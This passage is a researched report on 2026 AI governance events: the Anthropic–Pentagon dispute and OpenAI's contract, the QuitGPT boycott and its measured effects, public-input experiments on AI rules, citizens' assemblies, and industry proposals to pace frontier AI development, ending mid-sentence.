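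Anthropic was already supplying its Claude models to the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. Farrant (2026), in *'Cancel ChatGPT': AI boycott surges after OpenAI-Pentagon military deal*, reported that Anthropic would lose a $200 million contract from July 2025 unless it loosened its restrictions. The Pentagon wanted permission for "any lawful use" of the models. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) refused on February 26 to drop Anthropic's bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no human involved.

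Amodei objected to surveillance on principle, because he considered it incompatible with democratic values. A promise to obey the law would not have satisfied him, because the government can lawfully buy records of people's movements and web browsing, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He objected to autonomous weapons mainly because he thought today's AI was too unreliable, and he accepted that such weapons might one day be vital.

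Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell, quoted by DW, said the military had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement. Much of the dispute was therefore about whether the government, through its laws, or a company, through its contracts, should decide how the military may use AI.

On February 27, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the company lost its contract. OpenAI announced its own deal hours later, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026). The Pentagon also declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label that Amodei said no American company had received before. In *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei promised to challenge it in court.

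Courts have disagreed about the Pentagon's supply chain risk label for Anthropic. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reported in August that a California judge had called the label "unlawful retaliation". Anthropic had a separate, narrower case in Washington, according to Fortune's *Judge* (2026), and lost it. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that ruling in September and said one judge had dissented.

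### How OpenAI's terms changed

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) gives two reasons for the deal: the military needs strong AI because its adversaries are adopting it, and OpenAI wanted to calm the dispute between the government and AI companies. OpenAI had asked the Pentagon to offer every company the same terms, and it opposed the label on Anthropic. It claimed the same two limits as Anthropic plus a third, on high-stakes automated decisions.

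The contract nevertheless allowed "all lawful purposes", the phrase at the center of Anthropic's dispute. As additional safeguards, OpenAI would run the models only in the cloud, behind its own safety software, with its own security-cleared staff involved. It argued that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the device itself, which the deal did not cover. On March 2 it announced new terms on surveillance.

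| | Terms published on February 28 | Terms added on March 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance of Americans | No "unconstrained monitoring" of private information | No intentional domestic surveillance, even with purchased data |
| Work for intelligence agencies such as the NSA | Allowed under existing surveillance law | Needs a new agreement |
| Autonomous weapons | AI may not direct them independently where law or policy requires human control | None |

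The rule on purchased data addresses the objection Amodei had raised four days earlier. But the ban covers only "intentional" surveillance, so it may permit some incidental collection. Outsiders also cannot check what happens on a classified network. Transformer's *OpenAI's Pentagon red lines are a mirage* had called the original protections weak, and on March 8 The Intercept (2026) still objected that OpenAI offered no proof its limits would hold.

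Criticism very probably led OpenAI to change the contract. The company had just defended the first version as stronger than any previous agreement, and it had no other obvious reason to reopen it within days. eWeek's *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge 295% After OpenAI Accepts Pentagon Contract* quotes Sam Altman admitting, "We shouldn’t have rushed to get this out on Friday". It is harder to tell whose criticism mattered. Customers were leaving, but journalists and rival researchers were also criticizing the contract, and three days was too short for lost subscriptions to affect OpenAI's finances. QuitGPT objected to "killer robots" as well as surveillance, but OpenAI announced no new terms on weapons.

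### Pledges and departures

QuitGPT began before the Pentagon deal. TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott* traced it to political donations by OpenAI's leadership and to earlier government contracts, and reported about 17,000 signed pledges. The campaign claimed 1.5 million people by March 2, 2.5 million soon afterwards, and four million later in the year.

Both figures include more than lost customers. FOX 13 News' *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* reports that the 2.5 million included people who had cancelled, people who had pledged to stop and people who had only shared news of the boycott. Tom's Guide's *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT* reports that the campaign said it based the four million on website signatures, social media shares and "credible app usage data". Someone who signed, shared and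 cancelled could be counted three times.

Independent measurements do show a reaction. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) gives estimates from the app-measurement firm Sensor Tower. On Saturday, February 28, Americans removed ChatGPT from their phones 295% more often than on the day before. Over the four days to March 3, daily removals averaged three times their level in the previous 30 days. Sensor Tower gave no absolute numbers, and deleting the app doesn't cancel a subscription.

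The widely reported 13% fall in ChatGPT's US downloads that Saturday almost exactly cancelled out a 14% rise the day before. Daily US users also fell 13% on Saturday, but by Sunday they were only 2% below the previous week's level.

In percentage terms, Claude gained much more than ChatGPT lost. Its US downloads doubled in two days, and it rose from 124th place in Apple's US App Store in late January to first on February 28. ChatGPT's mobile audience was about 60 times larger than Claude's, so a small fraction of its users switching could produce a large percentage gain for Claude.

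ChatGPT removals stayed high, at 413% above the previous year's level in March and 132% above it in April, according to Sensor Tower figures cited by Futurism. Part of that increase is because ChatGPT had more users than a year earlier.

Apptopia, another measurement firm, provides a longer series in *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026) and its other monthly briefs. The table shows each app's share of daily US users among the leading chatbot apps.

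| | ChatGPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 57% | Under 2% |
| January 2026 | 45.3% | 1.5% |
| February 2026 | 42% | About 4% |
| March 2026 | 38.7% | 10% |
| April 2026 | 38.1% | 13.1% |

ChatGPT's share fell by about 3.3 points in March, the first full month of the boycott, but it had fallen by as much in February, and the deal came only at the end of that month. Google's Gemini had been taking users from ChatGPT since the previous summer. According to Apptopia, ChatGPT's US downloads rose 8% from February to March. The boycott may have prevented a recovery, but the data show no clear break in ChatGPT's decline.

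Claude's rise in March looks like a break from its earlier trend, since its daily users increased by 167% in a month. The number of daily users kept growing until June, but by August it had fallen 12.4% from that peak, and monthly downloads were 57% below their March high (Apptopia). Claude still had 14.4% of daily users in August, several times its share before the dispute. Some of that growth had other causes, because Claude's share had already more than doubled in February.

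Many of the new users kept ChatGPT as well. The share of Claude's US users who also used ChatGPT rose from 58.3% in January to 65.8% in May, and Apptopia concluded that Claude was "not stealing consumers on mobile from ChatGPT". In a later brief, Apptopia reported that ChatGPT users who downloaded Claude did spend 13.5% less time in ChatGPT over the next 30 days.

### Did the boycott cost more than the contract earned?

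A boycott outweighs a contract when the lost revenue exceeds what the contract is worth:

customers lost × revenue per customer per month × months away > value of the contract

*Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) put the value of OpenAI's deal at up to $200 million. ChatGPT Plus costs $20 a month, so OpenAI would lose $200 million in revenue if about 833,000 subscribers left for a year or 10 million left for a month.

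The next table assumes that everyone QuitGPT counted really left ChatGPT. Only the $20 price and the $200 million have a source. The share who had been paying and how long they stayed away are also assumptions.

| People who left | Share who had paid | Months away | Revenue lost | Compared with the contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 million | 5% | 3 | $4.5 million | 2% |
| 2.5 million | 5% | 12 | $30 million | 15% |
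| 2.5 million | 25% | 12 | $150 million | 75% |
| 4 million | 25% | 12 | $240 million | 120% |

About 5% of ChatGPT's users pay for it. The share is probably higher among people who join a campaign to cancel subscriptions, but a quarter may be far too high. The boycott's cost would have exceeded the contract's value only in the last row, which also assumes that all four million departures were real and none was counted twice. The boycott most likely cost OpenAI well under half of what the contract could bring in.

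Other considerations mostly make the contract more attractive. It may lead to larger ones, and refusing it could have exposed OpenAI to the treatment Anthropic got. OpenAI also no longer pays to serve customers who leave. But it may receive less than the contract's $200 million maximum.

Alberto, in *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?*, did a similar calculation and called the boycott "a rounding error". He assumed that 10 million users would leave, 5% of them paying subscribers, and that OpenAI would lose $10 million a month. He put that at 0.33% of OpenAI's $30 billion revenue target for 2026, though a full year's loss would be $120 million, or 0.4%. The contract is also small, at less than 0.7% of the same target, so a boycott could make it a bad deal without threatening OpenAI's survival. Alberto counts roughly 50 million paying subscribers, and losing fewer than 2% of them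 for a year would be enough to outweigh the contract.

Business customers provide a large part of these companies' revenue and rarely join boycotts. An employee who objects to the Pentagon deal usually can't cancel the firm's account. The manager who can cancel it has to consider price, security reviews and software the firm has built around a particular model. When a large firm does switch, though, thousands of users switch too.

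The government, however, was pushing some businesses away from Claude. Amodei said the supply-chain label barred contractors only from using Claude directly in their Pentagon contracts, so most of Anthropic's customers were unaffected. A cautious contractor might still drop Claude altogether. Alberto cites figures that put Anthropic's share of business spending on language models at 40% and OpenAI's at 27%. Anthropic therefore had a lot to lose if contractors left, and its app's popularity with consumers might not make up for the lost business.

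### Why worried people keep their subscriptions

Many Americans who worry about AI also use it regularly, so someone reading the polls might have expected a much larger boycott. But cancelling immediately inconveniences the subscriber, while one lost subscription has no visible effect on OpenAI, so each objector can reasonably leave it to others. Free users can leave easily, but OpenAI loses little revenue when they do. Apptopia estimated that about 43% of American mobile phone users had never used a chatbot app, so they had nothing to cancel.

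QuitGPT had some advantages that most campaigns against AI lack, including that people can switch chatbots in minutes. The historian Rutger Bregman, whom Alberto quotes, compared it to the 1977 Nestlé and 2023 Bud Light boycotts, which he thinks worked because they were narrow and easy, and because consumers had good alternatives to the products.

The ease of switching also weakened the boycott's message. QuitGPT recommended Google's Gemini along with Claude, yet Farrant described Anthropic as the last major AI company not to supply a new internal military network. People who moved to Gemini therefore punished OpenAI but did not necessarily avoid a company that supplied the military. Other AI companies could conclude that the risk came from signing a contract when it would attract attention, just after a rival had refused.

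### Which harms make people act?

In March 2026 the Social Change Lab, which studies protest and social movements, randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms from AI and then measured their willingness to act. Environmental damage scored highest on its index, at 100, followed by job loss at 58, harm to human relationships at 38 and human extinction at 14. The scores are relative, so 14 doesn't mean that 14% of people would act. More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, although signing a petition is easier than cancelling a service used every day.

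Anger was the only emotion that predicted action. People were also more willing to act over harm that was happening now and over harm to others they felt responsible for. The researchers assigned what people read but didn't control who became angry, so angry people may have been more likely to act for some other reason.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, had reached a similar conclusion before the boycott. They tested messages on 1,063 people and found that those about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilize, while those about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. They argue that existential risk does poorly because people avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives.

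Nuclear war is an obvious counterexample, since it threatened everyone and still inspired mass movements. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that the danger was not abstract to people in the 1950s and 1980s, who had seen pictures of Hiroshima and in many cases remembered bombed cities. If they are right, a serious AI accident could make extinction warnings more persuasive.

The Pentagon deal had much of what these studies recommend. A named company had made a decision about spying and killing that week, and people had a simple way to respond. But a message that fails with the public can still work on a small audience. ControlAI, a British campaign group with a team of three, used warnings about extinction to persuade more than a hundred parliamentarians to back AI safety measures.

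Campaigns about specific harms also tend to win remedies limited to those harms. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that anger about jobs or children will make AI a more important political issue and so create demand for broader safeguards. That may happen, but QuitGPT's success was narrower. OpenAI changed a clause about surveillance, and the new terms don't affect how it trains or tests its models.

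### When users trust only a regulator with a record

Users can't inspect a classified network or a company's safety tests, so they need someone else to do it. Game theorists who study AI regulation have therefore modeled users, developers and regulators as separate players. A simple version with invented payoffs shows how users' behavior can affect the other two.

Users gain 4 from a safe AI system, lose 6 from an unsafe one, and get 0 if they don't use one. A developer gains 5 if people use its system and loses 2 by making the system safe. A regulator that enforces the rules fines an unsafe developer 4. The regulator gains 2 from overseeing a thriving industry and loses 1 by enforcing the rules.

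If users adopt AI whatever the regulator does, the regulator gets a payoff of 2 by doing nothing and 1 by enforcing, so it does nothing. Without fines, the developer gets 5 by skipping safety and 3 by paying for it, so it skips safety, and users lose 6.

Now suppose users adopt AI only where the regulator has a record of enforcement. The regulator gets 1 if it enforces and 0 if it does nothing, because without enforcement it has no industry, so it enforces. The developer earns 3 if its system is safe and 5 − 4 = 1 if it isn't, so it makes its system safe. Users gain 4. All three do better than if everyone had stayed away, and users don't have to judge developers themselves.

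Not every user has to insist on a record of enforcement. If a fraction *f* do and the rest adopt anyway, an inactive regulator gets 2(1 − *f*) and an active one still gets 1, so the regulator does better by enforcing when *f* is above one half. The result also depends on the other numbers. If enforcing reduced the regulator's payoff by more than 2, it would prefer to have no industry, and if the fine were below 2, developers would pay it and carry on.

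Real users are much closer to the first case. Worried people keep using AI whether or not anyone enforces rules on it, so regulators have little reason to act and companies have little reason to want them to. If 1% or 2% of subscribers joined a boycott, the lost revenue might exceed the value of one contract, but that share is far below the half needed to change a regulator's behavior in this model.

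A careful company could gain from a strict regulator in such a market, because it could then prove to customers that it deserves their trust. Without a regulator, a company can try to show it is serious by publicly giving something up. Anthropic's refusal was believable partly because it lost a contract over it. If a Claude subscriber brings in $20 a month, Anthropic would need 833,000 extra subscribers for a year to replace the contract's $200 million, and its growth after February makes that plausible. Few companies could count on such a response, since a second or third refusal would attract less attention.

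Anthropic and OpenAI have both filed confidentially to go public, and public opinion may matter more to them once they have shareholders to answer to. Apptopia cites a CNBC report that Anthropic's filing would list public antipathy toward its product as a business risk. Investors can estimate that risk for consumer apps, where it is easy to measure how many users leave. The risk is harder to estimate for military work, because the Pentagon is both OpenAI's customer and the main judge of whether its own use is lawful, and it judges mostly in secret.

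## Citizens' assemblies and public input into AI rules

Some AI companies have asked the public for advice before making decisions, mostly about how a chatbot should behave. In the best-documented attempt, in 2023, Anthropic trained a model on rules that ordinary Americans had proposed and voted on.

### From a thousand strangers to one new rule

Anthropic's constitution for Claude was then a list of principles. During training, the model compared possible answers and learned to prefer those that better fitted the principles. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, built an alternative list from the public's suggestions. Written principles suited this purpose because, according to the Collective Intelligence Project's *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI*, the public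 can understand and contribute to them.

A survey firm recruited 1,002 American adults who roughly matched the population in age, gender, income and region. The organizers screened out people who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it with anyone, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. Participants then used Polis, an online platform where people vote on one another's statements. The organizers supplied 21 example statements to start, and each person voted on at least 30 statements before adding any of their own. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

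Moderators cut the statements to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense, insults and anything that this kind of training could not achieve, such as "The AI should report illegal activity".

The organizers did not simply count votes. Polis sorted participants into two groups with different voting patterns, and each statement's score was the share of one group that agreed multiplied by the share of the other:

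score = P(agree | group A) × P(agree | group B)

Suppose group A contains four-fifths of the participants and 95% of them support a rule, while only 30% of group B do. Overall, 82% of participants support the rule, but its score is the product of the two groups' support rates, 0.95 × 0.30 = 0.285. Anthropic's own constitution contained 95 distinct ideas, so the organizers took the highest-scoring public statements until they had 95, which put the cut-off at 0.723. A rule with 90% support in one group and 80% in the other would have scored 0.72 and narrowly missed the cut-off.

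This scoring protects a minority from the majority, but it leaves out most of what people disagree about. Many of the remaining rules were ones that hardly anyone would oppose, such as preferring the friendliest answer. If the two groups had disagreed about something important, the method would have dropped the issue without resolving it.

Staff merged similar statements from the public, reworded them as instructions to the model, and trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, one based on the public's statements and the other the standard one. About half the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped, but the public's put more weight on impartiality and on access for people with disabilities. The public model showed less social bias in all nine categories tested and did equally well at mathematics and general knowledge. Human raters found the two models about equally helpful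 but slightly preferred the standard model on harmlessness, by a margin equivalent to winning about 53 comparisons in 100.

The public model's answers also matched American political opinion slightly less well than the standard model's, by two to three points across the political spectrum. Huang and colleagues think this is because the public model declined more often to give an opinion, probably as a result of its rules on impartiality.

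Anthropic did not adopt the public constitution for Claude, but it reported in the Claude 3 model card in March 2024 that it had added a principle on disability rights from this exercise. The public's version asked for answers that are "adaptable, accessible, and flexible to people with disabilities". This is a documented case of public input changing a product. However, Anthropic chose which principle to take, and it had its own reason for choosing this one, because the model trained on the public constitution had shown a comparatively large drop in bias on disability.

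| Step | What participants decided | What the organizers decided |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | Nothing | Which public to ask, and how much its members had to know |
| Proposals | The content of 1,127 statements | The question, the examples and which statements to remove |
| Selection | 38,252 votes | The scoring formula and the cut-off |
| Wording | Nothing | How to merge and rephrase statements |
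| Use in Claude | Nothing | Whether to use any of the rules |

The political theorist Hélène Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, criticizes Anthropic for not repeating the 2023 exercise for Claude's 2026 constitution. A small internal team wrote it, with input from the model and a few outside experts. In 2025, Anthropic used an AI interviewer to ask nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries, within a single week, how they used AI and what they hoped to use it for. That was 80 times as many people as in 2023, but they did not vote on rules.

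### How OpenAI used public advice

OpenAI began by funding outside experiments. Its *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023) offered ten $100,000 grants for designing democratic ways to decide what rules AI systems should follow, within the limits of the law. Nearly 1,000 applicants competed for them, according to OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024). Rappler reported that 85% of one team's participants supported a clause, but the clause was only that a policy should be expanded and updated regularly as issues arise and AI's capabilities evolve. OpenAI then set up a "Collective Alignment" team to build on the prototypes. Landemore, who advised the grant program, thinks it fell far short of what OpenAI's reach could support.

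The new team published its main result, OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), in August 2025. It describes a study of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States. Participants had to read English. Each person saw between 5 and 20 prompts on which people might reasonably disagree, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained the ranking. They did not review the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. Instead, a reasoning model ranked the same answers by what the Model Spec seemed to require, and researchers looked for where the two rankings differed.

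The participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Some of that agreement may be because the model had already learned from data on human preferences. Most of the disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

Researchers and an automated system turned these disagreements into proposed changes. OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, postponed some and rejected others on grounds of principle or feasibility. They were less likely to adopt changes to rules higher in the Model Spec's hierarchy, so the public had the least influence over the most important rules.

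OpenAI had a fair reason for overruling some preferences. Participants judged one conversation at a time, and a permissive rule that looks harmless in one conversation could allow political manipulation across millions. An assembly could have heard that argument and answered it, but these participants had no opportunity to do so, and OpenAI acknowledges that it did not check the final proposals with them. It also acknowledges that such a heavily automated process may not be legitimate enough.

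Meta has held longer conversations with the public. Landemore describes a 2022 forum in which nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries discussed harassment in virtual reality in small online groups. Two later forums, each with more than 1,000 participants, covered AI chatbots, including how long they should keep users' data. The Collective Intelligence Project independently runs Global Dialogues, a series of online consultations that each involve about a thousand people across dozens of countries. It publishes data on what people want from AI, but companies don't have to act on it.

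The Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta exercises all dealt with how a product should behave, and none covered whether or how soon the company should train a more powerful model. A company has commercial reasons to find out how people want its chatbot to talk, so it might have adopted many of the same rules after ordinary market research. Giving the public a say over training would be a much larger concession, because the company could fall behind its rivals as a result.

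Campaigners are trying to give citizens' assemblies a role in international AI policy. Patel and Wilson (2025), in *Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, reported that organizers were setting up a permanent global assembly, though it would deal with climate first. In 2026 a coalition called Citizens' Track on AI asked the United Nations to include community assemblies and global deliberation in its new Global Dialogue on AI Governance. By September the coalition had published a white paper and recommendations for the next UN meeting but was still designing the assemblies.

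### Whom do Americans trust to run powerful AI?

In March and April 2025, three researchers at RAND, a policy research institute, asked a nationally representative panel of 2,000 American adults which kind of institution should be in charge. They presented the results in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) at the second conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI). On a ten-point scale, 78% rated the importance of monitoring the most capable AI systems at 6 or higher, and 48% rated it at 10.

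The survey then asked whom people would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable AI. The options were the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership, a multinational partnership, no oversight, or none of the above. "None of the above" was the most common answer. More than half of those who chose another answer picked one of the two partnerships. This is surprising because 72% of the sample rated the importance of American leadership in AI at 6 or higher.

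The researchers estimated how each of several characteristics affected these choices, holding the others constant. The table shows some of their estimates as odds ratios, so 1.23 means that the odds of choosing an institution over "none of the above" rise by 23%. Asterisks mark statistically significant effects.

| | Multinational partnership | Public-private partnership | US government | Private firms |
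|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each extra point on the importance of monitoring | 1.23* | 1.02 | 1.12* | 0.91* |
| Each extra point of concern about Chinese dominance | 0.96 | 1.05 | 1.14* | 1.11* |
| Men compared with women | 1.38* | 2.57* | 1.35 | 2.58* |
| Income of $100,000 or more compared with under $25,000 | 2.25* | 2.93* | 0.60 | 1.17 |

Someone who rates monitoring at 10 has nearly three times the odds of preferring a multinational partnership to "none of the above" as someone who rates it at 5. Worry about China has no significant effect on support for such a partnership, though it increases support for American institutions. A campaigner for international oversight would therefore probably gain more by persuading people that monitoring matters than by calming their fears about China.

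Sargent and colleagues interpret "none of the above" as having no opinion. It could equally mean that people distrusted every option, which would fit the low trust in AI companies and politicians that other polls have found. The question was about who should operate AI systems, and people can want the government to regulate AI without wanting it to operate AI systems. That may explain why the US government got less support here than in Gallup's question about who should write safety rules.

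Neither the list nor Balara's poll on who should oversee AI included citizens themselves as an option, so these surveys can't show how many people would prefer an assembly to Congress or a company. In *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance*, the legal scholar Kevin Frazier (2026) thinks polls can indicate only broadly how people would judge different proposals for regulating AI.

### An assembly to set the pace

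Landemore has argued for citizens' assemblies on AI since at least 2023, when *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, 2023) pointed to traditions such as Swiss open-air assemblies and Brazilian participatory budgeting. She later suggested that a worldwide assembly replace or join the appointed members of OpenAI's board, according to Democracy Without Borders. She set out her most ambitious version in September 2026, in an essay with Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) proposes that a global citizens' assembly help competing companies and governments slow down together.

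Landemore and Tang think the competitors are in a stag hunt, not a prisoner's dilemma. In Rousseau's parable, hunters catch a stag if they all keep to their posts. A hunter who leaves to chase a hare gets a small but certain meal, and the others go hungry. All the hunters prefer the stag and settle for a hare only when they no longer trust the others to stay.

These situations differ in what a company earns by racing against a careful rival. In the earlier two-company game it earned 5, more than the 3 that each earned when both were careful. Suppose it earns only 2, because its lead might end in a disaster for everyone, itself included. A company that thinks its rival will be careful with probability *q* can now expect 3*q* from being careful and 2*q* + (1 − *q*) = 1 + *q* from racing. Being careful is better when *q* is above one half, so if each company is confident enough that the other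 will be careful, no one has to impose a penalty.

If the lone racer still earns 5, greater confidence that a rival is holding back strengthens the incentive to race. Racing is then worth 1 + 4*q*, which always exceeds the 3*q* from holding back, and the gap widens as *q* rises.

The proposal therefore depends on how dangerous companies think racing ahead alone would be. If shared restraint is worth 3, a lead 5 and ruin 0, a company prefers shared restraint only if it puts the chance of ruin above 40%. If it counts ruin as −15, the threshold falls to 10%. Company leaders' calls in September for a slower pace fit the stag hunt, but they also fit a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company would like its rivals to slow down.

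Landemore and Tang argue that rivals need verification and a witness everyone believes in order to trust one another. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised outside evaluators employee-like access to their systems, which could provide the verification. But the companies would hire the evaluators and define the risk thresholds, so a rival company would have little reason to trust the verdict, and a rival government even less. An assembly that belonged to no company or country could be that witness.

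The members of a global citizens' assembly would have to represent humanity's diversity. If a lottery assigned seats in proportion to population, an assembly of 1,000 would have roughly 175 members each from India and China and about 42 from the United States, where most frontier companies are based. One model is a 2021 global assembly on climate. Its organizers drew locations at random, weighted by population. Local groups then recruited candidates in those locations, and the organizers drew 100 members from these candidates.

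The assembly's power would come from being believed, since Landemore and Tang see assurance, not coercion, as the way out of a stag hunt. Landemore's essay from August is more specific about what could follow from a decision without legal force. It sets out a three-stage process for writing a global AI constitution:

1. Companies use their own chatbots to consult hundreds of millions of people, and produce a draft within months.
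2. Participants from around the world discuss the draft with each other online, with AI systems as facilitators.
3. Local and national assemblies, with referendums where possible, feed into a global assembly that can ratify, amend or replace the text.

No court could enforce the result. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which governments can invoke against one another and whose violators lose some of their reputation. States and companies that refused to take part could also lose access to joint safety research or to favorable deals on chips. Landemore concedes that many signatories of the Universal Declaration violate it daily.

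A company or government that didn't trust its rivals might not trust the assembly either. Holding a lottery in China would need the Chinese government's cooperation, and American companies might suspect officials of choosing the candidates or limiting what they could safely say. The first stage of the August plan relies on ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI, none of which is officially available in mainland China, so Beijing could dismiss the draft as the work of American companies and their customers. The assembly would also depend on evaluators' access to data centers to judge whether a company had slowed down, and the pledges of access that the September essay relies on came from two American companies.

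### Experts, legislators or a lottery

The case for experts is that many questions about AI have right and wrong answers that don't depend on anyone's values. One is whether a new model could help someone build a biological weapon, and randomly chosen citizens can't answer that better than people who have spent months testing the model. Citizens would also depend on briefings, so whoever chose the speakers could steer the result. Some decisions have to be made within hours, which is too fast for an assembly.

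Advocates of assemblies can accept most of this. *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* (2026) leaves the diagnosis of incidents and the response to emergencies to specialists. Under its proposal, assemblies would agree before a crisis on the limits within which officials may act, and review afterward whether the officials had acted legitimately.

How much danger to accept in return for AI's benefits is a moral question. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, quotes Sam Altman as saying that the world should accept "some bad things happening" for the sake of those benefits and people's freedom to use AI. Austin objects that nobody elected Altman to make that choice. Altman may be right about the tradeoff, but his knowledge of AI doesn't make him an authority on what risks other people should take.

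That objection is also an argument for legislatures, since nobody elects the members of an assembly either. Voters can remove a legislator who gets AI wrong, but they have no such power over assembly members, whose role ends after the last meeting. Legislatures can also compel testimony and pass binding laws. Austin cites a Wall Street Journal poll in which 57% of Americans favored immediate federal regulation, so Congress would have public support.

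The philosopher Cristina Lafont argues in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020) that citizens' assemblies ask the rest of the public to defer blindly to people they had no part in choosing. Members may change their minds after weeks of evidence that everyone else has not heard. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* recommends that research on AI and democracy focus less on temporary groups chosen by lot and more on lasting publics and how they shape collective behavior. A union or a party can organize a campaign when a company or government ignores a recommendation, which a disbanded assembly can't do.

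Advocates reply that elections make legislators accountable to donors as well as voters, whereas assembly members have no elected seat for a super PAC to threaten. DemocracyNext's *AI governance* adds that choosing members by lot lets people take turns making decisions. Voters can also make the final decision on an assembly's proposals. In Ireland, an assembly of 99 citizens recommended legalizing abortion, parliament put the question to a referendum, and 66% of voters approved the change in 2018. In France, however, President Macron promised to pass on the proposals of a 150-member climate convention "without filter", then rejected or weakened many of them.

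The Irish assembly succeeded partly because a parliament and an electorate were ready to act on its advice. An assembly on AI in one country could work the same way. A global assembly has no parliament to act on its advice and no electorate to confirm its decisions, so Lafont's objection applies much more strongly to an assembly on the worldwide pace of AI than to one on a local matter such as New York's chatbot laws.

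Citizens' assemblies may be harder to defend on speed than on competence. National assemblies usually take months, while *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026) describes an emergency that is already under way. Landemore proposes starting with the fast online consultation and letting slower stages correct it. But the AI models that summarize people's answers have biases. Landemore cites an investigation by The Economist that compared 25 models with survey respondents in 88 countries and found that some were more secular or individualist than any society. Weinberg (2026) argues that democratic institutions don't yet have the capacity to govern deliberation that relies on AI. Because the fastest version of the plan relies most on these models, it gives the most influence to the companies whose pace it is supposed to set.

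DemocracyNext sees the slowness of assemblies as partly an advantage, because deliberation might slow decisions just enough to make them legitimate and safer. That benefit depends on companies waiting for the assembly to finish. If they kept training models in the meantime, the models under discussion would be replaced before a slow assembly reached a decision.

### Does a fair process make people accept the result?

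Much of the case for assemblies rests on the hope that people will accept a decision they dislike if they think the process was fair. Huang and colleagues cite the philosopher Iason Gabriel, who argues that AI should follow principles that people widely regard as fair, even though they will never agree on a single moral theory.

Evidence from other fields is mixed on how much fair procedures lead people to accept decisions. The psychologist Tom Tyler surveyed Chicago residents in the 1980s about their dealings with the police and courts, and found that people who thought they had been treated fairly were more willing to accept the authorities' decisions. *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance* (Esaiasson et al., 2019) reports many experiments on political decisions. Fair procedures made people more willing to accept a decision, but whether they liked the outcome mattered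 far more. People were also more likely to call a procedure fair when it gave them what they wanted.

None of the company exercises tested whether people would accept AI rules they had opposed. OpenAI did not show participants its final proposals. Anthropic had raters compare the two models, but its paper does not report asking people whose preferred rules had lost whether they accepted the public constitution. Rappler reported that taking part in one of the OpenAI-funded deliberations made people more likely to think the public could help guide AI, but that does not show they would accept rules they had opposed.

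A direct test would be fairly cheap. Researchers could ask people how fast AI should advance, then tell them about a decision that either matched their view or went against it. A random half would hear that a citizens' assembly had made the decision, and the other half that a company had. If fairness of process matters, people who disagree with the decision should accept it more readily when it comes from the assembly. The effect could be modest, since people in Lundgren and Tallberg's seven-country experiment cared much more about a proposal's aim than about who would be in charge.

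Even a large effect among the public might not slow AI development. The people who would have to accept an unwelcome decision about its pace are mainly executives, investors and government officials, some of whom would lose billions of dollars or a military advantage by complying. An experiment on ordinary adults can't show whether a fair lottery would persuade this group.

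## The 2026 proposals for companies to slow down together

In the second half of 2026, leaders at Anthropic and OpenAI published several proposals for pacing AI development, including at their own companies. Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities advance without stopping development. By early December the companies had not agreed on a common limit, though each had put off some work on its own.

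### From a petition to draft rules

The first text, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), was a statement by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies that came out on July 28. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI research, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They argued that the world might need time to deal with new risks, that competition kept any company or country from slowing down alone, and that nobody had the means to slow everyone down together.

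Many of the signatories were senior, including Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, its chief science officer Jared Kaplan, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Sam Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement helps create "common knowledge" that companies may need to coordinate. Each company now knows that people at the others think so, and that the others know the same about its own people.

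On September 12 Amodei went further and wrote that companies must slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes three steps:

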